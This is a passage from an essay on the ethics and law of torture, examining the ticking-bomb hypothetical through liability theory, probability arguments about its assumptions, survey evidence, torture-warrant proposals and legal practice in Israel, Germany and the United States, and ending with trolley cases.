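To show this, McMahan describes a case with only one victim. A captured terrorist has ordered his subordinates to torture an innocent person in a place his captors can't find. The captors can stop it only by torturing the terrorist until he reveals the location, and they will have to hurt him *more* than his subordinates would hurt the victim. McMahan thinks this could still be permissible. If so, the justification cannot be that torture reduces total suffering, because here it increases the total.

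McMahan argues that the terrorist is morally liable to be tortured because his own wrongdoing has made it unavoidable that somebody will suffer, so it is fair that he should be the one. Liability differs from deserving punishment. Retributivists may think it good in itself that a guilty man suffers, but in McMahan's view others may harm a liable person only if doing so helps to avert the threat or they cannot avert it without harming him. Once the bomb has gone off, torturing the bomber can no longer save its victims, so he is no longer liable to torture on their account.

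In *Torture*, Steinhoff (2006) reaches a similar conclusion with an example from the philosopher Phillip Montague. A doctor wants a heart patient to die, so he swallows the pacemaker the patient needs. The only way to recover it in time is an operation that will kill the doctor. Montague thinks the doctor should be the one to die, although his attack is already over. Steinhoff applies this to the film *Dirty Harry*, in which a kidnapper has left a girl to suffocate and a policeman stands on the kidnapper's wounded leg to make him reveal where she is. Steinhoff thinks saving one girl is enough to justify this.

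The two explanations give different answers about innocent people. Suppose that the bomber would hold out under torture but talk if his captors tortured his young daughter. The numbers of people harmed and saved are much the same, but the daughter is not liable, because she has done nothing wrong. McMahan thinks that harming an innocent person requires a "lesser-evil" justification, in which the harm prevented is *much* greater than the harm done. Preventing the million deaths in Krauthammer's version might meet that standard. His version is therefore a poor test of why torture might be permissible, since a reader who approves could be responding to the bomber's guilt, the death toll or both.

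McMahan's explanation also permits torture in more cases than most people who use the ticking bomb example intend. He applies it to an accomplice who did not plant the bomb but knows where it is and refuses to say. Mayerfeld asks whether an Iraqi in 2003 could permissibly have tortured a high-ranking American officer to find out which civilian areas needed evacuating, given that the planners of the invasion knew it would kill many civilians. One could answer that terrorists aim to kill civilians while the invaders only foresaw that they would, but then a person's immunity from torture would depend on a distinction that philosophers still dispute. McMahan could accept that the officer might be liable too, so the example doesn't refute him. But people who want an exception only for terrorists cannot rely on his argument alone.

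### Rejecting the first premise

Some absolutists accept everything in the story and still believe that torturing the bomber would be wrong. As Mayerfeld reports, Ben Juratowitch argues that torture uses unbearable suffering to break a defenceless person's will, and so turns him into an instrument for somebody else's purposes. On this view, no amount of guilt can make torture permissible. David Sussman, whose argument Steinhoff discusses, similarly argues that torture is distinctive because it makes the victim collude against himself through his own pain and fear, in a kind of forced self-betrayal.

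Most people who support an absolute ban on torture do not think killing is always wrong, and McMahan designed a case to exploit this. An agent of a vicious regime is torturing a captured resistance fighter on a small island. The fighter's comrades are on the mainland, a hundred yards away, and need an hour to get a boat. They can shoot the agent dead, disable him from a distance with a device that causes agony but no injury, or do nothing. McMahan argues that if shooting the agent would be permissible when nothing else could stop him, then inflicting an hour of agony must also be permissible, because it works equally well and harms him less.

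This is a strong argument against anyone who thinks that torture is wrong because it is more harmful than killing. It is weaker against Juratowitch, because the rebels use pain only to stop the agent from acting, while interrogators use it to make the bomber serve their purposes. McMahan accepts that using people is generally harder to justify than stopping them, but he believes that people can make themselves liable to being used. Otherwise, a terrorist could be liable to torture while planting a bomb and become immune as soon as he had hidden it, even if torture would save just as many lives.

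Steinhoff challenges Sussman by comparing torture to armed robbery. Like a torturer, a robber with a gun uses the victim's fear against her, and she hands over the money herself. Steinhoff sees only a difference of degree between the two. He also rejects Shue's suggestion that torture is especially wrong because the victim is defenceless. An army may use long-range artillery against soldiers who cannot fire back, and their defencelessness does not make the attack illegal under the laws of war.

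Absolutists can maintain their position despite all of these comparisons if they accept its consequences. Steinhoff imagines a maniac who will exterminate humanity unless somebody tortures one very bad man for an hour. Someone who believes that torture is wrong in every possible case has to refuse even then. Many people find this impossible to accept, but it is not a contradiction. Allhoff considers it self-evident that torture is permissible in the ticking-bomb case, and rejects Immanuel Kant's moral theory for ruling it out. He has no further argument for people who disagree, and suspects them of being disingenuous, which gives them no reason to change their minds.

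### Ten assumptions

The legal philosopher David Luban made a different objection in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005). He thought that people who tell the story are cheating, because they stipulate that there is a bomb and that the prisoner planted it, which a real official would not know. Once an opponent of torture has admitted a single exception on these terms, her opposition no longer seems to be a matter of principle, and the only question left is how much must be at stake to justify torture.

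Whether the ticking bomb's stipulations beg the question depends on why someone opposes torture. If she believes it violates human dignity whatever the facts, the stipulations assume nothing she denies, and she can accept them all and still oppose torture in this case. But if she opposes torture because officials so often torture the wrong people, stipulating that they have the right person removes her entire objection. She can then agree that torture is justified in the hypothetical without changing her mind about anything officials actually do.

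Other writers have added to Luban's list, and a full version of the story relies on about ten assumptions.

1. There is a bomb, and it will go off unless somebody defuses it.
2. It will kill many innocent people.
3. The prisoner planted it or shares responsibility for it.
4. He knows where it is.
5. His captors have no other way to find it in time.
6. He will stay silent unless they torture him.
7. He will talk if they do.
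8. He will talk soon enough.
9. What he tells them will be true.
10. Somebody will then be able to reach the bomb and defuse it.

Each of these may sound reasonable by itself, but the story needs all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an interrogator considers each assumption 80% likely. If they are independent, so that learning that one is true reveals nothing about the others, the probability that all ten are true is

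0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. If each is only 50% likely, the figure falls to about 0.1%.

In practice the assumptions would not be independent. If the police found bomb-making equipment and a marked map in the prisoner's flat, several of them would become more likely together. The interrogator should then multiply the probability of the first by the probability of the second *given the first*, and so on down the list. If the first is 80% likely and each later one is 95% likely given all those before it, the result is

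0.8 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.50.

Dependence between the assumptions can also lower the probability that all of them are true. A short fuse makes a search more likely to fail, but it makes the prisoner less likely to talk in time. A man committed enough to plant a bomb may also be committed enough to lie about where it is. If we know only that each of the ten assumptions is 80% likely, the probability that all ten are true could be anything from 0 to 80%.

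A low figure does not settle whether torture is permissible, because the assumptions differ in moral importance. Steinhoff imagines a woman under attack whose only weapon is a gun that is certain to cause her attacker terrible pain but has only a one-in-a-million chance of stopping him in time. He sees no reason why she should spare the attacker. If he is right, doubts about whether torture will work may not rule out torturing a guilty man. But if the third and fourth assumptions are both false, the captors are torturing someone who has done nothing and has nothing to tell them. McMahan agrees that this would be a far graver wrong than torturing a known terrorist when there turns out to be no bomb.

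Mayerfeld therefore argues that captors must be fully certain that the prisoner is guilty and is withholding the information they need. Proof beyond reasonable doubt would not be enough, because courts that use that standard still convict innocent people. Steinhoff points out that bodyguards may shoot a man who aims what looks like a gun at a head of state, even though it could be a water pistol. If uncertainty ruled out torture, it would also rule out self-defence and punishment. McMahan makes the same argument, but admits that the risk of error is generally much greater with torture. In practice, this greater risk matters more than the dispute about certainty. Bodyguards can see the man aiming something, while interrogators who are wrong about a prisoner may mistake his ignorance for stubbornness and hurt him more.

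### Has it ever happened?

Mayerfeld claims that no verified incident in the history of counter-terrorism comes close to the ticking bomb. He relies heavily on the political scientist Darius Rejali, who studied the French army's use of torture in the Battle of Algiers, which people most often cite as proof that torture works. Rejali found no ordinary soldier who described stopping a ticking bomb by interrogating a prisoner himself. He estimated conservatively that the French tortured at least fifteen innocent people for every member of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement. At that ratio, at most about 6% of their torture victims belonged to the FLN, and those members did not necessarily know about a bomb.

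Officials may also describe a case as a ticking bomb when it isn't one. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel examined the cases of eight Palestinians whom Israeli security forces had tortured. In five of them, the government replied that the prisoner was suspected of involvement in attacks that could have happened very soon. Prosecutors later charged four of those five men with offences, but none with plotting an attack due to take place after his arrest. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show how easily officials can use the argument when no attack is imminent.

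McMahan replies that nobody can prove that genuine ticking-bomb cases never arise, and he finds that claim implausible. He is right that a lack of verified examples is not proof, especially since interrogators work in secret. But interrogators have good reason to publicise their successes, so realists, who believe that such cases occur, should be able to name one.

People who make this argument have often cited the case of Abdul Hakim Murad. Police in the Philippines arrested him in 1995 and tortured him for weeks, and he disclosed an al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven American airliners. Luban did not dispute that the torture produced this information, but he pointed out that the police did not know of any such plot when they started. They would have tortured Murad in the same way if there had been no plot, or if he had known nothing about it. Saving the airliners therefore cannot justify the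 decision to torture him, because the people who made that decision were not trying to save them.

The example also fails to meet the third, fourth and fifth assumptions on the list. Mayerfeld notes that Murad confessed to the plot after 67 days of torture, but that the police had seized computer files describing it when they arrested him. The police did not know that he was involved in such a plot or that he had information about it, and they had another way to find out.

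Some critics go further and say that torture never produces useful information. Hassner, in *Stop Trying to Convince Americans that Torture Doesn’t Work*, gives good evidence against this. Between 1575 and 1610, the Inquisition in Toledo interrogated 1,046 people and tortured 123 of them. Of those tortured, 29% gave evidence that the court considered useful, after refusing to cooperate without torture. What they revealed matched what other prisoners had said voluntarily. This evidence makes the seventh and ninth assumptions more believable, but not the eighth, because Hassner says that even extreme methods such as waterboarding can take weeks or months to work, while the interrogators in Krauthammer's scenario have an hour.

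### Do people's verdicts follow the stipulations?

Allhoff assumes that nearly everyone, except perhaps Kantians, would permit torture in the ticking-bomb case. Hassner tested something similar by surveying 1,031 American adults, giving different groups different versions of an imaginary case about a detainee and a terrorist attack.

| Version | Supported torture |
|---|---|
| Basic scenario | 76% |
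| The detainee probably won't reveal anything new, but could help the CIA confirm its suspicions | 74% |
| The interrogation might last a month | 60% |

A clear majority supported torture in every version, but about a quarter opposed it even in the basic one. That is a large minority for a verdict Allhoff calls self-evident, although Hassner did not promise his readers the complete certainty that Allhoff stipulates. American opinion has also been less settled than these figures suggest. During George W. Bush's presidency, most Americans opposed torture in polls, even when the question mentioned an imminent attack.

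The difference between 76% and 74% could easily be due to chance. Hassner concludes that critics of torture will not persuade Americans by telling them it doesn't work. But in his second version, torture was still of some use because it could confirm the CIA's suspicions. *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture*, his journal article on the same research, describes such evidence as possibly fragmentary, outdated or merely corroborative, but evidence like that still has some value. The survey therefore did not test how people would react if they believed torture would achieve nothing.

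In a second survey, of 1,116 adults, Hassner asked those who supported torture whether they would still support it if it might last a month. Total support fell from 76% to less than half. When he asked why, 61% answered that a month was too long to deprive someone of sleep, while fewer than 35% chose answers about the information arriving too late to be useful. People seem to have objected to the length of the torture mainly because it was cruel. Scenarios with a one-hour deadline hide this objection because they leave no time for prolonged torture.

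Joseph Spino and Denise Cummins tested the case's hidden assumptions more directly in 2014. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, they surveyed hundreds of people online about versions of the classic case that each changed one of them. Support for torture fell when people read that it was likely to be ineffective or that other methods of interrogation were available. It rose when they read that the suspect was a terrorist or had planted the bomb himself, although they did not think this made him more likely to have information about the bomb.

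Spino and Cummins took the last result as a sign that people wanted retribution. They may be right, but McMahan's theory predicts the same result. If the bomber's responsibility makes torture permissible, people should be readier to approve of torturing the man who planted the bomb than a bystander who knows where it is. A better test would describe a guilty man who has no information. Someone who wants retribution might still approve of torturing him, but someone who thinks in terms of liability should not, because the torture could not save anyone.

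The experiments at least show that many people's approval of torture depends on the details. A person can consistently approve of it in the standard story and reject it in one where it probably won't work, because the two stories pose different questions. A politician who quotes her first answer in support of real interrogations misrepresents her.

For anyone who accepts the first premise, the ticking bomb refutes the claim that torture would be wrong in every possible case, even if no such bomb ever existed. It does not refute Mayerfeld's narrower ban, which covers only cases we can realistically imagine. Neither result is about what the law should be. McMahan thinks torturing the bomber would be morally required under the stipulated conditions, yet he wants the law to prohibit all involuntary torture. Steinhoff would allow Dirty Harry to torture a man to save one girl, but he argues against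 Dershowitz's proposal to let judges issue torture warrants.

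## From one justified act to a law: torture warrants and emergency exceptions

Someone who believes that torturing the bomber would be right need not support a law that allows it, as McMahan (2008) explains in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*. He thinks that if everyone obeyed the law on torture perfectly, it should allow torture in the few cases where morality does. But officials who are considering torture must judge whether their own acts are justified. Those with unjust aims usually believe their aims are just, and even decent officials will be tempted to invent a justification. Other countries can do little to a powerful state that protects its torturers. A law that copied the moral exceptions would therefore lead to much more torture than morality permits.

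Legal permission to torture would cause problems even if every official acted in good faith. Like Bentham's law about thieves, it would cover everyone officials believe is guilty, and over many cases some of those beliefs would be false. Torture also takes skill, so the state would have to recruit and train people before there was any bomb. The ticking-bomb story leaves out both problems because it assumes one prisoner, known facts and an interrogator who is already trained.

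### Ten thousand detainees

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country detains 10,000 people during a terrorist campaign, and that ten of them know something that could stop an attack. The law lets officials torture only detainees whom they believe to have such knowledge. The officials are good at their job. They identify 90% of the people who have vital knowledge and wrongly select only 5% of the rest. The numbers they select are

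rightly: 10 × 0.90 = 9

wrongly: 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500.

Fewer than 2% of the people they torture can tell them anything vital.

This happens because vital knowledge is so rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 detainees had it, the same officials would select 900 people rightly and 450 wrongly. When only ten have it, getting better at spotting them hardly helps, since finding all ten would add only one to the nine already selected. To select no more people wrongly than rightly, the officials would have to cut their error rate from 5% to about 0.09%, or one mistake for every 1,110 detainees who know nothing vital. The rarity of ticking bombs, which defenders of an exception often cite as reassurance, is therefore what makes the exception so inaccurate.

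Real error rates depend on whom a state detains. Schiemann (2017), in *Tortured Logic*, cites an estimate by Janis Karpinski, who commanded the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, that about 90% of the people brought in for interrogation as terrorists had nothing to do with terrorism. The CIA was more selective and had a lower error rate. Schiemann describes more than one in five of its 119 known detainees as innocent. The US Senate's intelligence committee, whose 2014 report is the source of that figure, found that at least 26 of the 119 did not meet the CIA's own standard for detention. The share without vital knowledge must have been higher, since someone can belong to al-Qaeda without knowing about any coming attack.

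Someone could still accept the 500 mistakes if the nine correct selections prevented attacks that would have killed thousands, but he would have to defend torturing people who have done nothing wrong. McMahan's argument that the bomber is liable to torture does not cover them, so he would have to show that torturing them prevents a far greater evil, which is much harder. The nine correct selections also might not prevent nine attacks, because some of the nine might lie or stay silent.

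Schiemann also examines what happens after the selection, using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The interrogator in his model wants information but would rather not torture. She cannot tell whether a detainee is cooperative, resistant or innocent. If she doubts a detainee who says he has told her everything, she will torture him again, even though he may be telling the truth. The interrogator tortures in seven of the model's eight possible outcomes. A detainee reveals everything he knows in only two, and both also involve torturing an innocent person. The model shows that abuse can occur without a sadistic interrogator, because she cannot tell what a prisoner knows, but it does not estimate how often each outcome would occur.

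### Exceptional cases and imaginary ones

In 1978, Shue conceded that he could not condemn torture in a case exactly like the ticking bomb. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), he denies that this concession justifies any policy. He argues that a state should not base its general policy on exceptional cases or its institutions on imaginary ones.

One mistake is to model a law on a case that could easily happen but is unusual. Somebody who breaks into a closed pharmacy to get an inhaler for a child who can't breathe is probably doing the right thing, but a law about who may enter pharmacies at night shouldn't be modeled on that case. The other mistake is to model a law on an imaginary case that leaves out facts that are always present. For example, a hospital that planned its rota around surgeons who never get tired would harm patients every week.

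Lawyers have long said that hard cases make bad law. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, Schauer suspects that ordinary cases do too. Judges in common-law countries often decide a dispute and announce a rule for future disputes at the same time. A judge has to concentrate on the people in front of her, so she may not notice how unusual their problem is. If it differs from most of the cases the rule will cover, the rule may be worse than one made without any particular dispute in mind.

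In *The Trouble with Cases*, Schauer and Zeckhauser find the same problem in legislation that follows notorious events. They attribute it partly to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. A lawmaker who has just watched a film about a nuclear bomb in Los Angeles may overestimate how common such threats are.

*Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply to Schauer, accepts that these biases exist but suggests that he judges the common law too harshly. Judges can learn from later disputes where a rule has gone wrong, which is one reason to agree. Torture offers little chance of such correction because interrogators work in secret and few of the people they wrongly torture reach a court. The ticking bomb hypothetical is also a worse starting point than a real lawsuit because its author was free to choose the facts.

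Vivid examples can bias opponents of torture too. The photographs of naked prisoners at Abu Ghraib are at least as vivid as an imagined bomb, but they are not good evidence of what would happen under a narrow, closely supervised exception.

### Who would do the torturing?

Shue's other main argument, which he shares with the social psychologist Jean Maria Arrigo, is that effective torture in an emergency would require a permanent organisation. An amateur is unlikely to get accurate information within hours from somebody determined to withhold it. Competent torturers would need instructors, doctors who can keep a prisoner conscious, researchers who study which methods work, and lawyers and managers to run the organisation. All of these people would have to be in place beforehand, because an emergency leaves no time to set up a training programme.

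Anyone who uses the story to justify a policy faces a dilemma. There is little reason to expect an amateur interrogator to get a quick and truthful answer, but if she is a professional, the torture is not an isolated act, because the state has spent years preparing for it. Hall, in *Torture & Ticking Bombs*, adds that the people who volunteer for such a job are unlikely to be careful about its limits. He also expects officials convinced that an attack is coming to torture the next-best suspect if the first prisoner reveals nothing.

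Bomb-disposal squads can train constantly for emergencies that seldom happen without endangering the public, because they can practise on dummy bombs. Torturers would find it harder to practise safely. Soldiers who volunteer for training in how to resist torture are poor stand-ins for a terrorist because they know it will stop.

The CIA's experience supports Shue. The agency had no trained torturers when it began its programme after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the Senate committee, it hired two psychologists who had worked in the military's resistance training but had never carried out an interrogation, and they learned the job while running the programme's first ones. The programme grew into a substantial organisation, with secret prisons in several countries, and the CIA eventually paid the psychologists' company $81 million.

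People who use the ticking-bomb argument usually describe a state that refuses to torture and loses a city. Shue points out that permitting torture may also lead to catastrophe, because a later government will inherit the trained staff, the buildings and the legal opinions, and it may have much worse aims. McMahan adds that a state which permits itself to torture loses any ability to stop others from doing so. He compares such a state to somebody who recommends vegetarianism while enjoying a steak. The historian John Langbein, whom Steinhoff quotes, warns that legalizing torture could create a group with an interest in keeping it legal.

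All of these are forecasts, and someone might reasonably think the loss of a city more likely or worse. But weighing that loss only against one man's pain leaves out the larger harms of permitting torture.

### Warrants, disobedience and a ban without exceptions

Three proposals have dominated the legal debate. Dershowitz (2004), in *Tortured Reasoning*, argues for torture warrants. The law professor Oren Gross prefers a total ban that officials may openly break in a catastrophe, leaving the public to judge them afterwards. Froomkin's *Oren Gross on Torture* (2004) reprints Gross's conclusion. McMahan wants a total ban with no arrangement for approving breaches.

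| Proposal | Legal status of torture | Who may approve it | Official who tortures the wrong person in good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dershowitz | Legal with a warrant | A judge, beforehand | Has the protection of the warrant |
| Gross | Always illegal | The public, afterwards | Depends on the public's mercy |
| McMahan | Always illegal | Nobody | Faces harsh punishment |

Dershowitz first made his proposal in Israel in the late 1980s. Israeli interrogators were shaking prisoners violently, forcing them into painful positions and putting smelly sacks over their heads. Whenever he condemned this, people asked him about the ticking bomb. He asked in return why, if that rare case was their justification, they didn't restrict the methods to that case and make the interrogator persuade a judge first.

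Dershowitz says he opposes torture, though he is often accused of supporting it, and he has deliberately not said whether he would approve of torturing the bomber. He predicts that officials in a real emergency will torture regardless of the law, so the choice is between secret torture and torture for which someone has to answer. He therefore doesn't need to argue that the law should allow torture because the act is right, but his case does depend on whether warrants would reduce torture. He expects they would, because a senior official would rarely sign an approval that the public will eventually read.

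Dershowitz supports his case for torture warrants with the history of wiretaps. In the early 1960s, when the US attorney general needed no warrant for a national-security wiretap, the Kennedy administration had Martin Luther King's phones tapped. Dershowitz thinks no judge would allow that today. Steinhoff replies that the attorney general had unlimited discretion over these wiretaps, whereas torture is already illegal, so torture warrants should be compared with a ban. He also doubts that an official who would break a ban would obey a judge's refusal, since the official could always say that the judge had not understood the danger.

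Dershowitz's other example is Zacarias Moussaoui, who attracted suspicion by taking flying lessons shortly before the September 11 attacks. Government lawyers did not request a wiretap because they expected a judge to refuse. The example shows that the need for a warrant can restrain officials. But Moussaoui was a member of al-Qaeda, so it also shows that a warrant requirement may protect the sort of person the ticking-bomb story is about.

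Steinhoff compares the history of torture in England and on the Continent. English courts had no power to order torture, and Langbein found only 81 known cases in which English authorities used it. On the Continent, where torture was a regular part of criminal procedure, judges used it extensively. This suggests that torture spreads when it is legal, but English officials also had less reason to use it. Continental courts generally needed a confession or two eyewitnesses to convict someone of a serious crime, while English juries needed neither.

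Warrants are also a poor fit for the ticking bomb case. Dershowitz would require one "when feasible", but getting one may not be feasible with an hour left. Judges would have time to consider an application mainly when the danger was less immediate, which is when the ticking bomb argument gives the least support for torture. Other critics object to any official approval of torture. *Heaven* describes Jeremy Waldron's argument that law which permits torture becomes corrupt in its essence. Kleinig predicts in *Ticking Bombs and Torture Warrants* that official approval would weaken the moral restraints on torture. Warrants would also be illegal under the UN Convention Against Torture, which rules out any justification based on war or "any other public emergency".

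Under Gross's proposal, an official who tortures must admit it and accept the legal consequences, though the public may then ratify what he did. Gross wants this burden to be heavy enough that officials torture only in exceptional circumstances. Elaine Scarry's *Five Errors in the Reasoning of Alan Dershowitz* recommends a similar test. An official who is not sure enough of her facts to risk her own liberty should doubt whether torture would produce any knowledge worth having. In the example with 10,000 detainees, an official who tortured a selected detainee would be wrong about 98 times in 100. A warrant would remove the threat of prison that would otherwise make her reconsider.

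That threat has to be real. Gross writes that most people believe officials would torture in a genuine catastrophe and "hope they will do so". Froomkin is right to find this worrying, because officials who think the public is secretly on their side will expect a pardon. The scheme also relies on officials to report their own crimes. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of its interrogations. A federal prosecutor later investigated both the destruction and the treatment of detainees, and brought no charges.

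McMahan does not think the law needs to provide for the ticking bomb. If one ever occurred, he writes, nobody would let a city be destroyed out of respect for a statute. He compares a total ban on torture to effective gun control, which would sometimes leave an innocent person defenceless against an armed criminal but would make everyone safer overall.

McMahan also considers officials who refrain from torture and then discover that it would have prevented an attack. He would tell them that they did the right thing given what they knew, because torture would have been unnecessary or useless in the great majority of situations that looked the same. He wants harsh punishment for anyone who tortures, even an official who turns out to be right. This is the least comfortable part of his view, because she would suffer for an act that may have been permissible. One possible defence is that leniency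 towards her would encourage others who are less sure of their facts.

### The comparison with killing

The law already makes exceptions to its bans on killing, and most of these objections seem to apply to those exceptions too. States train and arm thousands of police officers. These officers shoot people based on what they believe, and some of the people they kill turn out to have been unarmed. Section 34 of the German penal code, which Steinhoff quotes, even contains a general permission to break the law to avert a danger if the interest protected substantially outweighs the interest harmed. Few people conclude that the law should forbid all killing in self-defence, so anyone who raises these objections to legalising torture needs to explain why torture should be different.

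Part of the answer is that self-defence is easier to check. Like the bodyguards in Steinhoff's example, a police officer can usually see the threat, while an interrogator may mistake ignorance for resistance. The officer can also stop when the gunman drops his gun, and a killing leaves a body and often witnesses. By contrast, democracies have often used what McMahan, citing Rejali, calls "clean torture", which leaves no marks to examine.

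The law also needs an exception for self-defense more than it needs one for torture. People have to defend themselves against attackers every day, and a law that forbade it would leave many of them helpless. Ticking bombs are so rare that allowing torture in those cases would save few people, if any.

These differences do not separate torture from every kind of legal killing. The Obama administration selected suspected terrorists for drone strikes using secret intelligence about what they might do later. Dershowitz asked how the American Civil Liberties Union could want judges to review this programme when it had rejected torture warrants. The ACLU's *Targeted Killing and Courts* answers that the organisation never endorsed "killing warrants". But the comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts such strikes and rejects all torture because officials make mistakes.

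Legal systems do not always allow killing, even when it would save the most lives. After September 11, Germany's parliament authorised the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane that terrorists were about to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2006, largely because it would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects.

The law can sometimes keep an exception within reasonable limits, as it does with self-defence. Whether it could do so with torture is a factual question, and there is some evidence from a few countries.

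### Israel

In 1987 the Israeli government appointed a commission under Moshe Landau, a former president of the Supreme Court, to investigate the General Security Service. The service's interrogators had used force on prisoners and then lied about it in court. As Dershowitz recounts, the commission considered leaving the interrogators in a "twilight zone" outside the law, or pretending that they obeyed it. It rejected both options and decided that the law should regulate their conduct.

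The commission accepted "moderate physical pressure" on the basis of the defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm. Michelle Farrell, writing for E-International Relations, points out that the commission did not require a ticking bomb. Dershowitz objected that necessity is meant for a person in a sudden emergency, not an agency with a long-term policy. He also noticed that the commission refused to extend the defence to the interrogators' perjury, although the interrogators considered lying just as necessary.

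The exception came to be used widely. In 1998 the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem estimated that the service was torturing at least 850 Palestinians a year, about 85% of those it interrogated. B'Tselem was campaigning against the practice, but even if its estimate was several times too high, there could not have been enough ticking bombs to account for the number of people tortured.

Israel's Supreme Court outlawed the methods in 1999. It held that the necessity defence could not authorise them in advance, but that an interrogator charged with using them to save lives might still raise it. Dershowitz thought this unfair to interrogators, who would have to guess what a court would later decide. In practice they have faced little risk of prosecution. By 2022 the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, which had brought the 1999 case, had counted more than 1,300 complaints since 2001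 and no indictments.

The meaning of "ticking bomb" was loose from the start. In its 1999 judgment, the court said the danger could be imminent even if the bomb would not explode for days or weeks. In 2017 it refused to order a criminal investigation into the interrogation of As'ad Abu Ghosh. It also accepted that interrogators could consult their superiors before using special methods, an arrangement close to a warrant system without a judge. A year later the court dismissed a similar petition by Firas Tbeish, whom interrogators suspected of knowing about hidden weapons. It held that the need to act had to be immediate, but the attack itself could be further off.

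In November 2025 the UN Committee against Torture expressed deep concern about reports of a de facto Israeli policy of organised and widespread torture, which it said had gravely intensified since the Hamas attacks of October 2023. The necessity defence can't explain all of the reported abuse, since much of it happened in military detention during a war and much of it had nothing to do with getting information. But the committee had urged Israel for years to abolish the defence in torture cases, and Israel had not done so.

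### Germany

A kidnapping may be the closest thing to a real ticking-bomb case. In September 2002 law student Magnus Gäfgen abducted Jakob von Metzler, the eleven-year-old son of a Frankfurt banker. Police watched Gäfgen collect the ransom and arrested him, but he would not tell them where the boy was. Wolfgang Daschner, deputy head of the Frankfurt police, ordered an officer to threaten him with severe pain, and Gäfgen talked within about ten minutes.

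The police had the right man, he knew the answer, and the threat quickly made him tell the truth. But Gäfgen had killed Jakob before collecting the ransom. The police had far better evidence than interrogators usually have, yet they did not know that one of the hypothetical's essential assumptions, that the victim could still be saved, was false.

Daschner had recorded his order in a note for the file, so what followed was much like Gross's proposal. In 2004 a Frankfurt court convicted both officers, but it only gave them a warning and suspended their fines. Ambos, who considers this case alongside the Israeli ones, argues that the ban must be absolute in advance, but that an individual investigator torn between conflicting duties need not always be criminally responsible afterwards.

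The European Court of Human Rights was less satisfied when it ruled on the case in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010). It classed the threat as inhuman treatment, which the European Convention on Human Rights forbids as absolutely as torture. It held that almost token fines were too weak to deter other officers, and it was troubled that Daschner had later been put in charge of a police department. The judgment exposes a weakness in Gross's proposal, because when a court shows mercy to an official who meant well, other officials learn what penalty to expect.

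### The United States and "24"

In the United States, the hypothetical became part of official thinking. *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"* records that Tom Ridge, the outgoing head of homeland security, told the BBC in 2005 that the government did not condone torture but that it "could happen" under a nuclear threat. CIA lawyers had been considering such a justification since 2001, before the agency had interrogated anyone. According to the Senate committee, a draft memorandum that November cited Israel's example for the argument that torture might be defensible if nothing else could prevent imminent harm. The Israeli court, however, had allowed necessity only as a defence after the event.

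The CIA interrogations that followed differed from the ticking-bomb story. Interrogators waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the chief planner of the September 11 attacks, 183 times. They kept some prisoners awake for up to 180 hours, far longer than a ticking bomb would allow. The Senate committee examined the 20 successes that the CIA had cited most often and found each claim wrong in some fundamental respect. The CIA and the committee's Republican minority disputed this and maintained that the programme had produced valuable intelligence. But even valuable intelligence about al-Qaeda is a much weaker justification for torture than the location of a bomb.

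The story also reached soldiers through television. In the drama series *24*, which began in 2001, the agent Jack Bauer tries to prevent terrorist attacks, often by torturing people who then tell him the truth. Luban had argued that the ticking bomb lets liberals see torture as a rare exception while a culture of torture grows around them. In 2007 the journalist Jane Mayer reported in *The New Yorker* that Brigadier General Patrick Finnegan, dean of the US military academy at West Point, had visited the makers of *24* to ask them to stop. He said his cadets found it hard to accept that they must obey the law when Bauer's methods seemed patriotic and effective. Tony Lagouranis, a former army interrogator in Iraq, told Mayer that soldiers watched such programmes and then copied what they saw.

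These are anecdotes, and soldiers tortured prisoners long before television, but there is some experimental support. The political scientists Erin Kearns and Joseph Young showed students clips from *24*, and those who saw torture succeed became more supportive of it. The study measured opinions just after the clip, so it does not show how long the change lasted or what an interrogator would do.

Congress eventually chose a ban. A 2015 statute limits American agencies that question prisoners in armed conflicts to the methods in the army's public interrogation manual, with no exception for ticking bombs. The statute was still in force when Donald Trump, who had campaigned for president on bringing back methods "worse than waterboarding", left office in 2021.

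The earlier CIA programme is still obstructing the trials of the people it was meant to defeat. In April 2025 a military judge at Guantánamo Bay threw out the confession of Ammar al-Baluchi, whom prosecutors accuse of helping to finance the September 11 attacks. Al-Baluchi had confessed to FBI agents in 2007, after more than three years in secret CIA prisons, and the judge ruled that the torture there had tainted the confession. By then he had been in American custody for almost 22 years, and his trial had not begun.

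## Trolley cases and the attempt to isolate one moral factor

Torturing McMahan's bomber would save the same people as torturing the bomber's young daughter, but only the bomber caused the danger. If it is permissible to torture him and wrong to torture her, his responsibility seems to make the difference.

Philosophers test whether a factor matters morally by comparing their verdicts on two cases that are meant to differ only in that factor. The trolley problem is the best-known use of this method, and it shows how hard it is to change only one thing.

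### Changing one thing at a time

Besides the judge and the rioters, Foot compared her tram driver with someone who kills a person and uses his body parts to save others. Thomson turned this into the story of a transplant surgeon. Five patients will die without new organs, and a healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong for the surgeon to kill him for his organs, although this too would save five people by killing one.

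Foot argued that the driver should kill as few people as possible because he will kill somebody whatever he does. The surgeon can avoid killing anyone, and she thought his duty not to kill was stronger than his duty to help.

Thomson tested this explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch. If the bystander does nothing, he lets the five die but does not kill them. He therefore faces the surgeon's choice between killing one person and letting five die, yet most people think he may throw the switch. In another of Thomson's cases, somebody on a footbridge can stop the tram only by pushing a heavy man onto the track, and most people think it would be wrong to push him.

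| Case | What happens if the person does nothing | What the person can do instead | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | He kills five | Steer towards one | Permissible |
| Bystander | Five die | Divert the tram towards one | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Five die | Push one man in front of the tram | Wrong |
| Surgeon | Five die | Kill one man for his organs | Wrong |

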